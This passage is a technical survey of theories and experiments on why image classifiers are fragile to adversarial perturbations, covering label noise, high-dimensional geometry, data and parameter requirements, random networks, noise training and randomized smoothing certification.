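These experiments used data that might contain non-robust features, which a small perturbation can reverse. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed a dataset without such features. Every image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all white (+1) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can tell white from black perfectly even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9.

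Nakkiran trained an 18-layer network on 10,000 of these images. The network was robust after one pass through the training data, but by the time it fitted 99.9% of the labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image. Fragility requires both label noise and pixel noise. Without pixel noise, all white images would be identical, and no network could give some of them a different label. Pixel noise makes each image unique, so the network can memorise the wrong labels.

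Test images are too far from the mislabelled images for closeness alone to explain this result. Two white images differ by almost 0.2 in at least one of their 3,072 pixel values, and even the nearest of 1,000 mislabelled images is typically about 0.19 from a test image in the maximum norm. The attack moved each pixel by only 0.01. A classifier that was wrong only within 0.05 of the mislabelled images would fit every label and still withstand changes of 0.1 on nearly all test images. Gradient descent found a solution whose errors extend far beyond the mislabelled images. This is good evidence for the middle version of the claim, provided that the network can represent that robust classifier. Stopping training after one pass also gives a robust classifier, but it does not fit the wrong labels.

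Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose work Nakkiran was answering, accepted that overfitting can produce adversarial examples, but replied that removing these would still leave the ones that come from non-robust features.

### Exact fitting without wrong labels

Fitting correct labels exactly can also reduce robustness. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied linear regression where each label is exactly θ\*·x, for a true weight vector θ\* of length 1. Each x has more coordinates than there are examples, so many weight vectors fit the labels exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero reaches the shortest of them.

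This vector falls short in the direction of θ\* and also has a sideways part, at right angles to θ\*, which has no connection to the true function. Let a be the square of the shortfall and b the squared length of the sideways part. For normally distributed inputs, the ordinary squared error is a + b. An attacker who moves the input by up to ε, without changing the true answer, raises it to

$$a+(1+\varepsilon^2)\,b+\sqrt{\frac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\,b\,(a+b)}$$

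The attacker exploits only the sideways part. A penalty on the squared weights shrinks that part but increases the shortfall, so the model no longer fits the data exactly. With twice as many inputs as examples and ε = 0.4, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 raises the ordinary error from 0.50 to 0.52 and lowers the worst-case error only from 0.77 to 0.75. Exact fitting can do more harm with more inputs. With eight times as many inputs as examples, its worst-case error is 1.09, worse than always predicting zero.

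Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as the penalty. Donhauser and colleagues also tested early stopping on networks with one hidden layer that distinguish 1s from 3s in MNIST. They first removed every image that took any of three trial networks more than 100 passes through the data to fit, which should have removed most of the mislabelled ones. Robust accuracy was still higher at its best point during training than at the end, although choosing that point in hindsight exaggerates the benefit of early stopping.

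In a simulation with adversarially trained linear classifiers, flipping enough labels to prevent an exact fit lowered the worst-case error, so the exact fit did more harm there than the wrong labels. A well-chosen penalty lowered the error further.

### Networks trained on correct labels

Label noise cannot be the whole cause of adversarial examples, because networks trained on correct labels are fragile too. Neither Gilmer's concentric spheres nor the clusters in the theorems about gradient descent had wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues report that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. They suspect that networks also learn poor internal representations. They found that training with finer labels improved robustness, and Li and colleagues later found the same.

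Researchers have found wrong labels in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. Standard networks fitted these mislabeled examples, while adversarially trained networks did not. When the researchers gave random labels to 15% of an MNIST training set, an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had wrong labels. Adversarially trained networks also fail to fit some unusual images with correct labels, which lowers their accuracy on unperturbed images.

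Early stopping restored robustness on the adversarial squares and reduced adversarial examples on the noisy copies of two digits. On the digits, the network had learned the correct boundary by step 20 but had fitted all the wrong labels by step 160. Both problems are artificial and have a simple correct answer that the network learns before it fits the wrong labels. A photograph classifier may need much longer to become accurate, and it may not be robust by then.

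Paleka and Sanyal's comparison of three sets of CIFAR-10 labels is the best evidence of how much correcting the labels of photographs would improve robustness. The first set was the original labels, the second was the majority votes of three human annotators, with about 9% wrong, and the third had the same share of random errors. They trained a 34-layer network on each set until it fitted every label. Random errors clearly reduced robustness, but the network trained on the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels, so correcting the annotators' mistakes would have gained very little robustness. A likely explanation is that human annotators tend to mislabel unusual images, which probably have few test images near them.

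## Theorems that place the cause elsewhere

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons why every known method produces fragile classifiers. A robust classifier may not exist. It may exist but take too much data to identify. The data may identify it, but finding it may take too much computation. Or nobody may have found the right algorithm yet. The training explanation fits only the fourth reason, and theorems support each of the other three.

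### Distances in high dimension

Arguments that no robust classifier exists usually rely on concentration of measure. In a high-dimensional space, almost every point lies close to any set of reasonable size. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, the band within 0.1 of the equator covers 10% of the surface. In 500 dimensions, the same band covers about 97%, so a short step from almost any point can reach the other half of the sphere.

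Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, apply this to classifiers of every kind. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the unit sphere in n dimensions. Let V be the highest density of that class's examples, compared with an even spread over the whole sphere. A random example of the class is then either misclassified or within a distance ε of a different answer, with probability at least

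$$1 - V\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

If the class fills half the sphere evenly, V is 2. In 500 dimensions, a distance of 0.2 then gives a probability of 99.99%. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

Images lie in a cube because each of their values runs from 0 to 1, and a similar theorem holds there for Euclidean distance. If two classes each filled half of the CIFAR-10 cube evenly, at least 99.9% of images would lie within a distance of 1 of an image given a different answer. But photographs do not fill the cube, and the guarantee weakens quickly for a concentrated class. If the images of a class use only half the range of each pixel value, their density is 2³⁰⁷² times that of an even spread. The theorem then guarantees nothing for perturbations up to length 18, which is more than the distance of about 11 between two random images from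 that class.

The guarantee is also weak in the maximum norm. A classifier based only on whether one pixel value exceeds 0.5 divides the cube in half, and a perturbation of 8/255 can change its answer on only about 6% of random images.

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions without making the images more varied. They prove that doubling the picture's width doubles the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier. The picture's length as a vector also doubles, so the larger digits are no harder to classify robustly. Networks with standard training still became much more fragile as the digits grew, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the weakness of the training process. Adversarially trained networks followed the theorem's prediction. But an adversarially trained network was far more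 fragile on CIFAR-10 than on digits enlarged to almost the same number of pixel values, so the variety of the images seems to matter more than the number of dimensions.

The theorem casts doubt on the premise that some settings of the weights are robust. Its defenders would have to show that photographs are spread out widely enough for it to apply, but Shafahi and colleagues concede that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images.

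### One error in a million

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, start from the classifier's mistakes. This is the work with two concentric spheres that Davis's essay cites. Consider all the points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong. Among sets of a given size, a cap around one pole is the set that lies farthest from the remaining points on average. In high dimension even a small cap reaches almost to the equator, where nearly all the points are. If the error rate is μ, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

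$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.21, and one in a billion gives 0.27.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found average distances close to this limit. A network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million random points, yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) reports a similar effect for strings of n bits, where an attacker who can flip on the order of √n bits can raise an error rate from 1% to 50%.

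On the spheres, any classifier that is 99% accurate on new inputs must misclassify some point near most of them, whichever optimiser produced it. The training explanation is therefore not needed there to account for why accuracy extends to new inputs but not to slightly altered ones.

However, the theorem does not constrain a classifier with no errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes bounds like this one, which depend on an existing error rate, from bounds that hold for every classifier. A perfect boundary exists between the spheres, and the network with an ellipsoidal boundary learned it when every training step used new points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier from the distances between examples. Two points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, while a pair that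 includes a point on the outer sphere is usually at least 1.64 apart.

One of Gilmer and colleagues' own experiments supports the training explanation. They started the ellipsoidal network at a perfect boundary and continued training. The average loss kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps an attack could again find adversarial examples. Training moved the network from a robust solution to a fragile one because the fragile one had a lower average loss. This is direct evidence for the weak version of the claim, and it supports the middle version on these data.

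The theorem also leaves most of the fragility on real images unexplained. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. The geometry therefore doesn't rule out a network that makes as many mistakes but is several times as robust.

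### Too few examples

A robust classifier might exist even if the training data are not sufficient to identify it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues study two classes with normally distributed inputs. The class means are θ\* and −θ\*, and every input has independent noise of the same size. A simple way to learn a linear classifier is to multiply each training example by its label and use the average of the results as the weights.

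Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, every entry of θ\* is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The table shows the typical accuracy of this method, with and without an attack that can move every input by 0.5.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | less than 0.01% |
| 5 | almost 100% | about 57% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 99.6% |

When a classifier is trained on one example, each of its weights is mostly noise. The noise nearly cancels when the classifier scores an ordinary input, but an attack can make all of it add up towards the wrong answer. With a million input features and proportionately larger noise, one training example is still enough for high clean accuracy, while robust accuracy requires about 100. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this gap grows with the square root of the number of features and that no learning algorithm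 can avoid it.

This is an objection to the strong version of the claim, because a designer who minimises the worst-case loss on too few examples gets a classifier that is robust on those examples and fragile on new ones. More data may not always help. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi) studies robust training with a simplified loss on similar data. When the permitted perturbation is as large as the class means, adding examples eventually makes the model worse on unperturbed inputs.

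The data requirement is easier to meet than it first appears. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that in the same model one labelled example is enough, given enough unlabelled ones, which are usually much cheaper. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about the data, relatively few examples are enough to identify a robust classifier whenever one exists. In the theorems about clustered data, a shortage of data cannot explain the fragility, because the nearest-neighbour rule is robust when it uses the same training set from which gradient descent learns a fragile network.

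### Too few weights

A network may also be too small to fit its data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. Suppose a model with p adjustable numbers fits n examples with d inputs each, and its training error is lower than the noise in the labels by an amount κ. Apart from logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of the order of

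$$\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting n labels takes roughly n weights, but fitting them smoothly takes roughly nd, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 dimensions each, that is roughly 50,000 weights versus 154 million.

The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends it to some distributions with heavier tails. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any bounded data, but its bound for networks is only of order √(n/p), which is less than 1 whenever there are more weights than examples. The paper also proves a bound of order n^(1/d) for functions of every kind. For CIFAR-10 that is 1.004, and the bound is too weak to matter unless the training set is astronomically large.

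If a network has too few weights, no setting of them can make it both smooth and a close fit to the training data, so the premise that robust settings exist fails. This result doesn't cover networks that stop short of fitting the label noise. A large Lipschitz constant also doesn't imply low robust accuracy, since a function can be steep in places that no attacker reaches from a real image. Having enough weights only makes a smooth solution possible. The theorem that a single perturbation can flip the prediction on every training example holds for any number of neurons, so extra weights do not stop gradient descent from reaching a fragile solution.

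For CIFAR-10, network size is not the only obstacle to robustness, because the robust network in the RobustBench comparison had the same architecture as the one with no robust accuracy.

### A classifier that is too hard to find

For their main theorem, Bubeck and colleagues construct a task for which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples is enough to identify it, but no efficient statistical query algorithm can find it. Such algorithms use averages over the data, each known only to within a small error, and have no access to individual examples. Gradient descent uses data in much the same way, because each gradient is an average over examples. According to Min and colleagues' summary of the result, the number of queries needed to learn an ordinary classifier grows polynomially with the number of inputs, while a robust one takes exponentially many.

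Knowing the whole distribution of the data does not always make the best robust classifier easy to find. Someone who knows the distribution can maximise ordinary accuracy by choosing the more probable label for each input separately, but for robust accuracy the choices at neighbouring inputs affect one another. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) proves that finding the best robust classifier is then NP-hard in general, so an efficient method would also solve many other problems that seem intractable. The paper notes that the problem is easy for some distributions, including normal distributions.

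These results also count against the strong version, since a robust objective doesn't help if nobody can minimise it. But they prove only that hard tasks exist, not that recognising photographs is one of them. People recognise photographs without being fooled by the same tiny changes, which suggests that at least some kinds of learner can find a robust solution.

### Networks that nobody has trained

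If networks are already fragile at their random starting weights, gradient descent cannot have created the fragility.

A linear classifier shows why inputs might lie close to the decision boundary in high dimensions. In d dimensions, a random weight vector w is nearly perpendicular to any given input x, so the score w·x is small compared with ‖w‖‖x‖. The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, typically about ‖x‖/√d. An input of length 100 with 10,000 coordinates is therefore typically about 1 from the boundary.

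Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, prove the same result, up to a logarithmic factor, for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They scale the weights so that an input of length √d produces a score of around 1. At such an input, the slope of the score is at least some constant. It stays that steep within a distance of order √ln d, because moving that far switches off only about ln d of the strongly active neurons in each layer, and each layer has many more. Following the slope therefore changes the sign of the score within that distance. The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which another classifier is robust, so the fragility here comes from the network rather than the data.

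Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, dropped the requirement that the layers shrink. They show that a random network of fixed depth is almost linear over a large region around the input, so a step along the gradient flips its output just as it would for a linear classifier. But a random network with at least d³ layers of a suitable width gives almost the same output for every input on the unit sphere, so it has no adversarial examples. For CIFAR-10, that would take 29 billion layers. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the remaining limit on width and allowed many other kinds of neuron. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers random convolutional networks, a standard design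 for images.

These theorems describe most random weights. The weights that fit 50,000 labels are a minute fraction of those and could have quite different properties. A random network's outputs are also unrelated to the labels, so an "adversarial example" for it is just an input at which the output changes sign. The theorems therefore seem to challenge the third premise, that gradient descent selects fragile weights from a range of possibilities, but evidence against the middle version would have to come from random weights that also fit the data.

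Training also changes the quantities that the proofs depend on. Daniely and Schacham's more general theorem does not need random weights, but it does require the score at the input to be small. Training raises the score on the correct side, and if the slope does not rise as fast, the boundary moves away from the input. In the example of 50 perpendicular clusters, a random linear classifier would have its boundary at a distance of about 1 from each cluster centre, compared with 14 for the averaging network and 50 for the robust one. Training in this example therefore reduces fragility considerably compared with a random network, but leaves the network far more fragile than it could be.

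Some of the randomness may survive training, as it does in directions in which the data do not vary. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd from even MNIST digits, with each image scaled to a length of 28. For most of the 1,000 digits they attacked, a change of a few units changed the network's answer, where ‖x‖/√d is 1. On this task the trained networks were only a few times more robust than the theory predicts for random ones. This does not establish that the cause is the same, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain almost linear.

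Even if all the fragility is present at the start of training, the weak version of the claim still holds, because the ordinary objective contains nothing that would remove that fragility.

### Image sets with a known ideal classifier

For real photographs, nobody knows whether the most accurate possible classifier is robust. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, avoided this difficulty by making image sets for which they could compute that classifier. They divided face photographs and MNIST digits into pairs of classes, such as "smiling" and "not smiling", and fitted a probability model to each class. Each model consists of many flat sheets in the space of images, with ten directions of variation per sheet for faces and six for digits, plus a little random noise in every pixel. They then trained and tested on new images drawn from these models.

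The probability of each image under each class was known, so a classifier could always choose the more probable class. This is the Bayes-optimal classifier, and no other can be more accurate. It was about 100% accurate on all 15 image sets, 12 of faces and three of digits.

The ideal classifier's robustness depends on how the two classes vary. If the noise is small and equal in both classes, and the sheets vary to a similar extent, it in effect chooses the nearest sheet. It then withstands any change smaller than half the distance between sheets of different classes, however many dimensions the images have. Richardson and Weiss call such image sets symmetric.

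The ideal classifier can be fragile if one class hardly varies in some direction while the other varies a lot. Suppose both classes have a mean of 0 in that direction, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. Their densities are equal about 0.03 from the mean, so the ideal boundary is within about 0.03 of a typical example of the first class. Richardson and Weiss created this asymmetry by adding a very noisy component to each class. In the set of male and female faces, the average length of the change needed to fool the ideal classifier fell from 3.3 to 0.9. Changes to face images are almost invisible below 1.5 and plain to see at about 3.

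The asymmetric sets undermine the second premise, at least if the designer insists on the best possible accuracy. As with the weak features in linear models, the data make a fragile classifier more accurate, so better optimisation would not help.

The symmetric sets test the training explanation more directly, because the ideal classifier for them is robust. On each set, Richardson and Weiss trained a convolutional network, a linear support vector machine, and a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF), which classifies an image by a vote of training images, giving nearby ones more weight. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the change needed to fool each classifier on five of the sets.

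| Task | Ideal classifier | Convolutional network | Linear machine | RBF machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Heavy makeup or not | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digit 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The convolutional network was at least 98% accurate on all 15 sets and more fragile than the ideal classifier on each. Wider and deeper networks were no more robust. More data did not help noticeably, even with a million training images, which is evidence that a shortage of examples was not the cause here. The RBF machine learned a much more robust classifier from the same training images, so high dimension and limited data did not make fragility unavoidable.

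It is harder to say which part of training caused the fragility. The linear machine is trained to maximize the margin, yet it was the most fragile because no flat boundary fits these classes well. The limits of the model could also partly explain the convolutional network's fragility. Richardson and Weiss did not show that their network can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust on these sets. When they trained it adversarially, the only setting that made it robust also reduced its accuracy considerably. The RBF machine also lost some accuracy, averaging 95% on the face sets. The second premise concerns settings of the network's own weights, so a robust ideal classifier does not by itself confirm it.

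A simpler example of theirs comes closer to doing so. Each class consisted of noisy copies of a single face, and each image had 49,152 values. The ideal boundary was a flat plane midway between the two faces, which is much easier for a network to learn than a boundary between thousands of varied faces. The convolutional network still learned a fragile boundary.

The construction of the symmetric sets suggests a mechanism for the fragility. Each sheet varies in a few directions and has noise of only 0.01 per pixel in all the others, so the training images give little information about how the network should respond to larger changes in those other directions. Theorems about data in a small subspace predict that a network keeps some of its initial random sensitivity in such directions. Richardson and Weiss report that their adversarial examples lie off the sheets, which fits this account, but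 they did not test where the sensitivity came from.

The ranking was the same on real images. On five tasks with real face photographs and on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the convolutional network and the linear machine were fragile and the RBF machine was more robust. But the RBF machine was about seven points less accurate than the network on the CIFAR-10 pairs, so part of its advantage may reflect a different tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Real photographs may also contain asymmetries that the artificial sets exclude. The artificial faces are blurry but realistic enough that networks trained on them were, on average, only about five points less accurate on real photographs than networks trained on real ones.

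## Experiments that vary the random noise and the optimiser

If networks are fragile because training never exposes them to noise, adding noise to the training images should make them less fragile. If the optimiser causes the fragility, changing it should change how fragile they are. Researchers have tried both, usually keeping the data and the network's design the same.

### How long random noise must be

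In high dimension, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the attacker's shortest route across a flat boundary. Random noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the attacker's perturbation to cause an error, as the formulas for linear models imply. Here d is the number of input values, so the factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for networks trained on ImageNet.

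In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that, with high probability, this relation holds for linear classifiers up to constant factors. They extended the result to curved boundaries, but only if the curvature is very slight. For random noise on a 224 × 224 photograph, their condition requires the boundary to be flatter than a sphere whose radius is 30 million times the image's distance from the boundary. Real networks may well violate this condition, so the measurements matter more than the theorem.

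Fawzi and colleagues mixed random and worst-case noise by drawing m directions at random and letting an attacker search for the shortest combination of them that changed the network's classification. The theory predicts that this perturbation must be √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted one. On four image networks, the average length was within 10% of the prediction for every m tested, from d/4 down to d/100. An attacker limited to d/100 random directions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as usual, which may still be hard to see. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) found that similar predictions for purely random noise also matched the behaviour of deep image networks.

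This geometry explains why adding small amounts of noise in training has little effect. If the noise is normally distributed and about as long as the shortest successful attack on a CIFAR-10 image, and the boundary is flat, a noisy copy of the image has about a 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ chance of crossing it. The noise still slightly penalises steep slopes, as it does in linear models, but it practically never produces a misclassified copy for training to correct. In the feature-averaging example with 50 clusters, random noise would have to be about 14 times as long as the noise in the training data to reach the boundary.

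### From an error rate to a distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned the same geometry around, using a network's error rate under random noise to predict how close its adversarial examples are. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every coordinate. It then moves the image towards a flat boundary by a normally distributed amount whose standard deviation is also σ, however many dimensions there are. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies cross the boundary, its distance from the image must be

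$$D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

An error rate of 1% corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise has a length of about σ√d, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for a 224 × 224 photograph. The nearest error is therefore 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy for the CIFAR-10 image and 167 times closer for the photograph.

To test the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had an error rate of 1%, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. For one photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The predicted distance to the nearest such error was 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label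 found one at 0.189.

Ford and colleagues' results suggest that networks tolerate random noise yet fail under attack because a nearly flat boundary passes close to the image. This is a simpler explanation than strange "pockets" of error that random sampling misses, which the same two facts can seem to support. It leaves open why the boundary is so close, but it gives a target for training, since moving the boundary away must lower the error rate under noise.

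The formula also indicates that training provides many errors to learn from only if the noise is much larger than the attack. If σ is 0.1 and the boundary is 0.5 away, noise causes an error on about one noisy copy in 3.5 million. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes through the data, or about 10 million copies, so training would include roughly three such errors. With σ = 0.4, the same boundary would cause errors on 11% of copies.

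Strong noise also makes images harder to classify, because it hides what is in them. Ford and colleagues trained and tested networks on CIFAR-10 images at several noise levels. Accuracy on noisy test images fell from 94.8% at σ = 0.025 to 77.5% at σ = 0.15 and 62.2% at σ = 0.25, even though accuracy on noisy training images stayed above 99%. The networks learned to withstand noise on their training images, but much of that tolerance did not carry over to new images. Including noise in the training objective is therefore not enough to remove errors under noise, at least with 50,000 training images.

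For any classifier, however it was trained, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality uses the error rate on noisy copies of an image to limit how far those copies typically are from an error. If 1% of the noisy copies are misclassified at σ = 0.1, then at least half of them lie within 0.23 of an error. The limit applies only to the noisy copies, so a classifier could satisfy it and still be robust around clean photographs. The networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to the limit.

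### Networks trained on noisy images

Ford and colleagues compared standard training with two alternatives. In noise training, they added Gaussian noise to each image, at a strength drawn at random between zero and a fixed maximum. For the second alternative, they used an existing network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on worst-case perturbations. The table gives accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five levels of severity. Shot noise resembles the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. The overall average leaves out Gaussian noise, which was used in training.

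| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Pixelation | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 59.3% | 74.0% | 92.2% |
| Noise up to σ = 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 58.9% |
| Noise up to σ = 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 81.2% | 41.5% |
| Worst-case perturbations | 80.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 77.0% |

Noise training improved accuracy most on corruptions that resemble noise and seriously reduced it on low-contrast images. This is probably because a network trained to ignore small variations in brightness also ignores them in low-contrast images, which contain no larger ones. On ImageNet, training with noise up to σ = 0.4 raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% and lowered clean accuracy only from 75.9% to 74.2%.

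The gains under attack were smaller. Ford and colleagues report that noise training moderately improved robustness to small worst-case perturbations, and that adversarial training, which uses such perturbations, improved it more. Adversarial training also increased the distance to the nearest error more than noise training did, but noise training did more to raise the level of noise an image could tolerate. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the flat-boundary formula, because its nearest errors were farther away than the formula would predict from its performance under noise.

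On MNIST, an adversarially trained network withstands small changes to every pixel, apparently by rounding each pixel to black or white, but it was less accurate than a standard network under random noise. Its accuracy was 78.2% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for the standard network, and 27.5% under "pepper" noise, compared with 81.4%. Robustness to one kind of attack therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to random noise. The link between them depends on the decision boundary being nearly flat at the relevant scale.

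### Voting under noise

Noise is more useful if the classifier also uses it when making predictions. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with a network trained on noisy images. To classify a picture, they make many noisy copies, run the network on each, and return the most common answer. This method, called randomised smoothing, guarantees that no attack up to a certain Euclidean length can change that answer.

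The argument is easiest to follow with two classes. Suppose the network answers "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. An attacker who moves the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all networks with the same share p, the one that loses the most "cat" answers has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with every "cat" answer on the near side. That boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original picture. After the attack, the share of "cat" answers is

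$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a probability. The share stays above one half, and "cat" still wins, as long as the length of δ is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For example, if σ = 0.25 and the network labels 99% of the copies "cat", R is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. No other network with the same share can do worse than the one with the flat boundary, so the guarantee holds regardless of the network's design or training.

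Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Even if all the copies agree, a sample of that size cannot guarantee a radius above about 3.8σ. The table shows the best result at each radius on 500 test photographs.

| Radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy guaranteed at this radius | Noise level σ |
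|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These are gains against worst-case perturbations, and no stronger attack can undo them. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a length of 97 on a 224 × 224 photograph, while the guaranteed radius in the first row is 0.5.

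The guarantee is much weaker in the maximum norm. Changing each of an image's d values by ε produces a perturbation of Euclidean length ε√d, so a Euclidean radius of R guarantees protection against such changes only up to ε = R/√d. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, a radius of 0.5 allows a change of 0.0013 per value, about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Covering the usual limit of 8/255 would take a radius of 12.2. Even if the classifier gave 99% of noisy copies the same label, that radius would require noise with σ = 5.2, while pixel values run only from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, the same limit would require a radius of 1.74 and noise with σ = 0.75.

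Higher resolution does not solve this problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of a picture can tolerate stronger noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat the same information. If the larger version's sides are four times as long, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ and the guaranteed radius can both be four times as large. But √d is also four times as large, so the guarantee in the maximum norm does not change.

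A proof that uses only the vote shares cannot guarantee robustness beyond R. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any perturbation longer than R, some network with the same shares would change its answer. A particular network may still be more robust than its guarantee. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to protect regions of other shapes with other kinds of noise, along with several negative results about smoothing.

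The ImageNet figures reflect two changes, noise in training and a vote at test time. For a linear classifier, the vote always gives the same answer as the classifier, so any benefit must come from training. In a network with an irregular boundary, the vote can also smooth out narrow regions of error. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the underlying network may still be fragile when it classifies a single clean picture. Smoothing therefore shows that noise can be part of an effective defence, but is weaker evidence that a lack of noise in training causes the fragility.

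### Noise in the weights

A trainer can also add noise to the weights. Weight-noise injection makes a small random change to them before calculating each gradient. Sharpness-aware minimisation uses the worst change v within a distance ρ instead:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(\theta+v,x_i,y_i)$$

This resembles the robust objective, but the maximum is over changes to the weights, and the same change applies to all the examples. In practice, the trainer approximates the maximum with one gradient step on each batch of examples.

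If a network's loss stays low under every small change to its weights and biases, it also stays low when an attacker adds the same small perturbation to every image. This is because the first layer calculates Wx + b, where W contains its weights and b its biases, so adding a perturbation δ to every image x has the same effect as replacing b with b + Wδ.

However, attackers usually design a separate perturbation for each image. A change to W can have the same effect as any one of these perturbations, but it may raise the loss only on that perturbation's image, which has a weight of only 1/N in the average. The average loss can therefore stay low under every permitted change to the weights, even though each image has an adversarial example.

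Random weight noise has the same weakness as random input noise. In a network with ten million weights, a random change typically has only about 1/3,000 of its length in the most harmful direction. Tolerance to weight changes also depends on how the network divides its scale between layers. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every answer, and therefore every adversarial example, unchanged. But a given change to the next layer's weights then has ten times the effect. A flat loss around the final weights is therefore an unreliable sign of robustness, although the two can occur together, as they did in the particle-jet classifiers.

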